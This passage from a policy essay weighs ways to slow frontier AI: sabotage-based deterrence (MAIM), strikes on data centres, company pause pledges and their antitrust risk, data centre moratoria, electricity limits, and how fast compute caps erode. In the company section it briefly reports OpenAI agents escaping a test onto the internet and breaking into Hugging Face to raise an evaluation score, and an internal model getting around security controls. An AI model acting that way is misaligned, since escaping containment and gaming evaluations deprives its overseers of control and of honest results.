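(1 − *s*)*G* − *C* − *sL* > 0,

so the threat deters when *s* is greater than (*G* − *C*) ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the prize is worth 100, the attempt costs 5 and the further damage is also 5, the saboteur needs a better than 90% chance of success. If the further damage is 100, 48% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. When the prize is enormous, a saboteur must either be almost certain to succeed or threaten much more than the AI project.

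Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, objected in March 2025 that MAIM offers too little of either. A country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. In the formula, this puts *L* close to zero, so the saboteur in the example would need a 95% chance of success.

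*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM can be useful even against a country that races regardless. That country would have to spend money on protecting its project, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused all inspection. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to reduce danger, but it describes a slower race, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an act that would stop every other project.

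MAIM would be much less destructive than burning all GPUs if it worked as intended. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast it with "melting all GPUs". A saboteur would have to disable only the project that alarmed it, and if the threat alone were enough, nobody would lose any chips.

### Seeing the danger in time

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the most serious problem is with the red line, the point at which a government would attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. He expects the recursion would take months to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to respond.

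MIRI replies that others expect a recursion to move too fast for states to respond in time, and that waiting for one to start before acting leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years. Even if those projections are right, spies would have to notice the change, analysts would have to convince their leaders, and the leaders would have to try milder measures before harsher ones.

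A recursion would also be less visible than a hidden data centre. It could begin in a building that every intelligence agency already knew about, and the building would look the same from outside whether people or AIs were designing the experiments. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the original proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could do it because security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax". But if foreign spies can easily watch a laboratory, they can also steal a model from it, and criminals or terrorists might too. MAIM therefore gives governments a reason to tolerate weak security that they would otherwise want to fix.

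Even with good information, two governments might disagree about whether a project had crossed the line. AI tools speed up research a little more each year, and a developer could automate one task after another without any single step justifying an attack. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often make it more capable after training.

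Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the plan for getting them is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit inspectors. But the threat is convincing only if a government can already tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspectors for that. The government could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a power station or an ordinary data centre, but then it would be blackmailing its rival over things that posed no danger.

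Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

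These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but both concern events that are hard to miss, such as a power outage or an aircraft crossing a border. By contrast, two governments could argue for a year about whether a company's research had become "fully" automated, while the company kept working.

### How much damage sabotage does

The best-known cyberattack on a weapons programme did limited damage. Around the end of 2009, the Stuxnet worm led Iran to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, or about 11%, the figure MIRI uses. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials believed the campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, noting that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attack and arguing that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing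 weaknesses in its plant.

A similar loss would barely affect AI, because factories could replace 11% of the world's AI chips in about two months at the 2025 rate of production. It would also be harder to inflict than the damage at Natanz, which had thousands of nearly identical machines under one roof, while AI developers use several kinds of chip in many places. MIRI adds that operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. If a saboteur corrupted a training run instead, the developer could return to the last good copy of the model.

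Attacking only one company would not solve the problem. In December 2025 OpenAI was using about 9% of the world's AI computing power. If a rival had destroyed all of it, the US government could have asked Amazon or Microsoft to lend OpenAI some of the chips they were using for other work. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that large data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so big and hot, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced hardware for months or years. Both claims are plausible, but blocking supplies would leave existing chips running.

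Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions shows how far a determined saboteur might have to go. It ranges from cyberattacks to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics over a wide area and might set AI development back by years. Such an attack would do far more harm than burning all GPUs, since it would also disable hospitals, water supplies and the power grid.

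A physical attack can destroy its target and still leave the attacked country more determined. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's government believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq then moved its effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The raid's defenders regard it as a success because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and never got a bomb.

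The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that Iraq's leaders had been drifting towards a weapon without a firm plan, and that the raid led them to adopt one. By her account, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. Defenders of the raid can answer that without it Iraq might have had plutonium by then as well. Nobody can know, but it is hard to credit the raid alone with keeping Iraq from getting a bomb, since that also took a war and years of inspections.

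Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's continuing efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran again eight months later. A country that relies on sabotage should therefore expect to repeat it, and each time its target will know more about what to protect.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how a large commercial data centre would withstand a military attack. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud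 company of that size.

Iran launched the strikes in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. Although the strikes had nothing to do with stopping an AI project, they are still useful evidence about damage and repair.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites meant to back one another up. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that many customers had planned for the loss of only one zone, so their backups failed too. Banks and payment services were among those that lost access, according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*.

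Amazon struggled to repair its sites in the region, which Iran had hit more than once by the end of April. A ceasefire was in effect by then, but Amazon still expected to need several more months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

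A few drones can therefore disable a modern data centre for more than six months, far longer than factories would need to replace its chips. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. It also shows that such attacks would harm many people with no connection to AI, unless developers kept AI chips and ordinary services at separate sites.

The strikes give less support to the idea that such attacks could stop a developer. AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI company could do the same. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so losing a few sites in the Gulf hardly affected its total capacity. The strikes also encouraged better defences. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering building underground.

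Underground data centres would weaken MAIM and make it more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, and the balance would be dangerously unstable. States would have no intermediate forms of escalation to use before a missile strike.

The Gulf strikes provide almost no evidence of how a country at peace would respond to an attack on its data centres, because the United States was already bombing Iran. If China struck data centres in Virginia or Texas in peacetime, it could not assume that Americans would treat the attack as one more incident in a war.

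### Escalation and belief

Threats of small attacks are credible, but such attacks do too little, while attacks large enough to stop a country's AI development could start a nuclear war. Mueller describes much of this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks American nuclear and conventional forces would do much to discourage a large attack on the US AI industry, and that China's forces would protect its industry in much the same way. Below some uncertain threshold, a rival could mount subtler attacks without much fear of nuclear retaliation, especially if it expected nobody to trace them. But attacks that are easy to hide are also likely to achieve less.

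The RAND critics worry most about a false alarm. If each government believed that a rival might soon gain permanent dominance, but could not tell when, both would grow more suspicious as they watched for signs. Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that frightened governments might attack even without such a doctrine. But officials who have prepared an attack and promised to carry it out may find it easier to order one on poor evidence. Clearer communication would reduce that risk only if each side believed the other.

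MAD handled fear differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations with a simple model. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of launching the strike. Attacking pays only if a successful strike would be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a prize worth 13 is enough to justify a strike with a 90% chance of working, but the prize must be worth 910 if the chance is 10%. Submarines and hidden missiles kept that chance very low during the Cold War, so leaders could risk waiting even when they were afraid. In the model's AI race, a country that waits and loses cannot strike back, because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, the country that waited suffers as well.

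Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, never on retaliation. They add that it doesn't matter whether anyone can trace the sabotage. This answers some of the criticism, but it also means that MAIM lacks the threat of retaliation that made waiting safe under MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

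The case for striking is weaker if a superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power. In another chapter of the book to which Mueller contributed, the political scientist James Fearon thinks it very unlikely that even AGI could give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal. Nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and isolated computers. If China agreed with Fearon, it would have less reason to risk war over an American project. War would then be less likely, but China's threats would also be less convincing and would do less to slow the Americans down.

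China might also prefer to follow closely behind. Mueller and Delaney both point out that China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and focus on using them. Sabotaging those companies would then be against China's interests.

Delaney has tried to put numbers on all this. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together these make

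0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney describes 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but by his own definitions it is the chance that MAIM does so and the United States also gives way. The chance of a six-month delay from attacks alone would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 17-point difference covers the worst cases, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to yield. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who broadly shares them should expect MAIM to produce a settlement only about one time in four, and should worry that a dangerous confrontation is not much less likely.

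Neither government has adopted MAIM as a public policy. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still described the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American planning. It recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against anyone who steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure, which would discourage the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

RAND's researchers also want to make AI harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks no single moment would justify a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two of his colleagues also recommend focusing on resilience and say they do not aim to restrict the pace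 of progress. Their approach could make war less likely, but it would not stop a careless developer or, if Yudkowsky is right about where the race leads, save either country from disaster.

### Force behind a public rule

Yudkowsky had already called for force against data centres as a way to enforce an international agreement. In March 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that governments should agree to shut down large GPU clusters, cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap over time, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wanted the member countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

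Many readers remembered the air strike but forgot the treaty. He was proposing that states enforce a public rule, much as they enforce other laws, not inviting private groups to attack anyone. Critch's objection to AI companies holding such power therefore does not apply. MIRI's later draft treaty takes the same approach but includes milder steps before any attack.

Under MAIM, each government decides when a rival has become too dangerous and may keep its own projects running meanwhile, whereas Yudkowsky's rule sets the same limit for everyone, and that limit applies well before a model becomes dangerous. Investigators can count chips and measure electricity, but they may never agree on whether a research programme has become fully automated. A government that had stopped its own large training runs would also find it easier to persuade others that an attack was self-defence and not an attempt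 to win.

MIRI recommends moving MAIM's red lines earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. They say that inspections could support earlier red lines if a red line at recursion proved too late, and that rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and punish cheating. On this view, MAIM is a way to reach a treaty. This is more convincing than treating it as a substitute for one, although governments would have to get through the unstable period before inspections began.

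An earlier red line makes an attack easier to justify but no less dangerous when the target has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed members should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. That risk is justified if an unchecked race would almost certainly kill everyone. A government that put the chance at 2% could justify threatening an air strike only if it believed the threat was very unlikely to end in nuclear war, and an opponent that knew this might test whether it would carry out the threat.

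## Slowdowns by companies and limits on data centres

A company can postpone its next model without asking a rival, and a government can refuse to allow new data centres on its territory. Neither step needs a treaty or a threat of force. In 2026 the leading American AI companies tried mild forms of delay, while members of Congress, state legislators and city councils pursued limits on new data centres.

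### What the companies proposed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its 2023 safety policy to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. In June it added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic's conditions are that several well-funded developers in more than one country stop on the same terms, and that each can check the others.

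The subject became more urgent in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

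Later that month more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. As of 28 July, nearly half the signatories worked at Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, reprints the text in *Import AI 467*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down or mention a limit on computing power.

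Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and he proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check its safety practices, whatever other companies did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which he thought would need government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they would cooperate and others could verify their cooperation.

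None of these steps would cap the number of chips or FLOP. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only taking long enough to make each model safe. He wanted to restrict only China's computing power, by keeping export controls.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed the essay within hours. Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised similar access for outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which doesn't mention any plan from Musk himself. Donald Trump responded the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen.

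Critics objected to Amodei's plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. An industry-wide slowdown designed by Anthropic could help it stay ahead, so Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the plan was too weak. He compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

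### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

An agreement between the companies to pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they normally condemn an agreement to produce less without hearing any justification, and Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like such an agreement.

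The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that stops by its own decision faces little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal pact is much riskier. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and tell them when to stop. This would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause credible are also good evidence of an agreement.

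Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to the public differently, but a company would find out only after years of litigation, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its damages.

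On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Expressing the same opinion is very different from agreeing to restrict output, so the claim looks weak on those facts alone. The lawsuit could still discourage companies from meeting privately to settle the details of a slowdown.

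Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption. Both were right, because a company can admit evaluators or delay a model by itself but takes legal risks when it promises a competitor to do so. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring all leading developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

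The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave companies some political cover for admitting evaluators but did not oblige them to slow down.

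### What the companies did

Besides pausing after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). These were responses to particular failures, and they did not keep new products off the market for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month.

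Anthropic announced its first substantial delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

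In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked Congress to require such restraint from every company near the frontier. He wanted a law that required risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and that blocked the training or use of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. He also wanted a waiting period before a company could use a much better model to help develop the next one. He still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A limit on ability would be closer to what Yudkowsky wants than a limit on speed. But it would be hard to apply before training, which is why MIRI's draft treaty caps FLOP instead.

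There is no sign that the companies cut their spending on computing power, and none of them promised to. Companies order chips long in advance, so Amazon's $220 billion infrastructure budget and the summer's jump in Broadcom's chip shipments are poor evidence of how they responded to the September essay. But Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and an AI company of its size normally spends much of its money on computing.

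A delay in training achieves less if the developer keeps adding chips. Suppose Anthropic's supply grows as fast as the world's, by 3.3 times a year. After a six-week delay, it would have about 15% more computing power. If it used all of that on a run that would have taken 90 days, the run would take 78, and the company would recover 12 of the 42 days it had given up.

### How large a lead a company can afford to spend

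Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other estimates are smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which run only on their owners' or partners' computers. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

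If the followers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month one. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so Anthropic may have more time than the comparison indicates. Followers also learn from the leader's products and publications, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leader did. But once another company takes the lead, further restraint by Anthropic no longer slows progress at the frontier. At least one rival was not visibly holding back. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind's chief attributed much of the progress of its Gemini models to using AI to help build later AI models.

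Slowing down may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may have thought the delay too short to matter. But the rise does not support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

Six weeks is also short compared with the time Amodei thinks researchers need. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and no developer complied. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now considers models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, the case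 for a longer delay is much stronger than it was in 2023.

### Fourteen days between generations

Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. The waiting period Amodei wants in law would last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

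The effect depends on how fast new generations arrive. If a generation takes *T* days to develop and a wait of *w* days holds up all work on the next, progress falls to

*T* ÷ (*T* + *w*)

of its former speed.

| Time to develop each generation | Speed with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
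| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

The rule would barely slow development at the pace of recent years but would slow it sharply if AI systems began producing their successors within weeks, so it is well suited to the danger Amodei describes. However, the slowdown would be smaller than the percentages suggest, because staff could continue the research with the previous model during the wait.

After reading the new pledge, Häggström changed his comparison in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), writing that the car was slowing only to 85 km/h. This reduction of about 6% is close to the 7% in the table for generations that take six months. He also supposed that there might be six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the two-to-three-month waits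 Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. The longer delay could give researchers the year or two Amodei hopes for, but only if every leading company had to observe the waits.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei believes that a company at the front can get others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A leading company that slows down therefore reduces the pressure on its rivals to race, which is a benefit even if none of them follows its example.

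### A national stop on new data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres in the United States. It would last until Congress passed laws protecting workers, consumers and the environment and requiring the government to review AI products before release. Sanders has also warned that people could lose control of AI, so the proposal addresses Yudkowsky's concern more directly than most limits on construction.

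The bill would also forbid exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws. This could matter more than the halt on construction, because companies could otherwise install the same chips in Canada, Malaysia or the Gulf. Under the export ban, Nvidia would have few places to send new chips except existing American data centres and countries with similar rules, so demand might fall far enough to reduce production. Together, the two measures would come close to a limit on the world's supply, though China could still install its own chips.

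Congress has not passed the bill, and Trump could veto it. He backed more data centre construction at the September meeting with AI executives, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. These changes could get a moratorium a hearing, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

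### State and local bans

States can act without Congress. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause approvals of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned at a former paper mill. In February, New York legislators had proposed a pause of at least three years.

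Many towns and counties have stopped issuing permits for data centres, usually for six months to a year. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban after residents objected to a secretive project near the wells that supply its drinking water. Residents usually complain about electricity bills, noise, water and the loss of farmland. Few local campaigns focus on superintelligence, which helps them attract people who don't fear it. But a developer can therefore satisfy them by building its own power station or using less water, and still train any model it wants.

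Local opposition has delayed a lot of construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of blocked American projects and $46 billion of delayed ones between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the following three months. These totals include projects that went ahead later or somewhere else, so they overstate how much computing power opponents prevented.

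A city's refusal may change little. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre just outside the city limits. Annexation would have supplied the data centre with city water. The developer kept the site, changed the cooling system to use much less water and made a separate deal for electricity.

Singapore suspended approvals for new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, and much of the demand moved across the border to Malaysia. In the Malaysian state of Johor, capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, including planned sites, according to the market researcher DC Byte. Cheap land and power also attracted companies to Johor, so the suspension did not cause all of this growth. AI training would be even easier to move than most of the services in those data centres, because it doesn't need to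 be near users.

In Ireland, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2021. According to the country's statistics office, Irish data centres still used 31% more electricity in 2022 than in the year before, 20% more in 2023 and 10% more in 2024. Their share of metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Companies that already had permission kept building and filling their existing buildings. Growth took years to slow, and that delay would be a serious weakness for anyone who expected dangerous AI within that time.

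### What a building stop leaves running

A moratorium on construction would not affect existing chips. A developer could still move chips from running chatbots to training, or rent space in another company's building. A new site just below Maine's 20-megawatt threshold could still power about 14,000 H100s and their cooling, enough to exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

Owners could also replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. If every owner installed the newest chips every year and nobody added any power, computing capacity would still multiply by 1.4 each year, compared with 3.3 recently. After three years, the stock would be 2.7 times its original size instead of 36 times. A strict worldwide building stop would therefore greatly slow the growth of computing power but not end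 it. A stop in one country would do much less, because the new chips would go elsewhere.

A ban on new data centres would cost less than destroying chips, and a government could lift it at any time. Existing services would continue but become more expensive as demand grew. Builders would lose work, and towns would lose tax revenue. Owners of existing data centres would gain, just as owners of existing chips would gain from a halt in chip production.

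### Electricity as a limit

Electricity shortages are already slowing data centre construction, even without a moratorium. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency reported that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, and that companies will not build all of them. Grid connections take years, and power equipment is scarce. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site. Musk's company has done this with gas turbines for its data centres around Memphis, but turbines are also in short supply.

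The agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. That is an extra 386 terawatt-hours, or 44 gigawatts running continuously. The 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would have needed about 28 gigawatts if all of them had been H100s. AI would then have 72 gigawatts in 2030, about 2.6 times as much. If chips also became 40% more efficient every year for five years, that power could support

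2.6 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 14

times as much computing as in 2025. This is growth of about 1.7 times a year, roughly half the recent rate. The estimate is rough, since efficiency could improve faster and the agency may have underestimated how much power companies will find. But if it is nearly right, electricity will slow the growth in computing power more than anything the AI companies have promised.

China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips, while American companies have the chips but are short of electricity. A moratorium confined to the United States would worsen the American shortage and leave China's supply unchanged. It would therefore shrink the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI would need in order to slow down further, unless strict export controls also kept the unused chips out of China.

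## How long a limit on computing power would last

Treaties, export controls and electricity shortages can limit how many calculations AI developers perform, but developers keep learning to do more with each calculation. A limit that prevents a dangerous model this year might therefore allow one a few years later.

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls by two-thirds in a year, methods have improved threefold. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from data, including text that AI models write for training other models.

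### How fast methods improve

By the best-known estimate, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Anson Ho and colleagues derived this figure in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training that taught models to reason through problems step by step.

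Most newer estimates are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, and its main method gives about sixfold. The February 2026 article from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold.

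The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the smallest amount of compute yet used to reach each of several levels of ability. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average came to nearly 60-fold. The results ranged from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another, and a critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. But the critic thought threefold a year was too low. When the critic and the author compared forecasts, both thought it likely that within a year somebody would match a recent DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of the compute.

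### A simple model

Suppose a dangerous system would need *D* FLOP with today's methods, a treaty caps training at *C* FLOP, and methods improve *g*-fold each year. The cap then prevents that system for

log(*D* ÷ *C*) ÷ log(*g*) years.

If *D* is 10²⁸ and the cap is 10²⁴, as in MIRI's draft treaty, methods must improve 10,000-fold before anyone can build the system legally. This takes about 8.4 years if methods improve threefold each year, and four years if they improve tenfold. The table applies the formula to each estimate.

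| Estimate | Improvement each year | Years the cap lasts | Years if the rate is anywhere in the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
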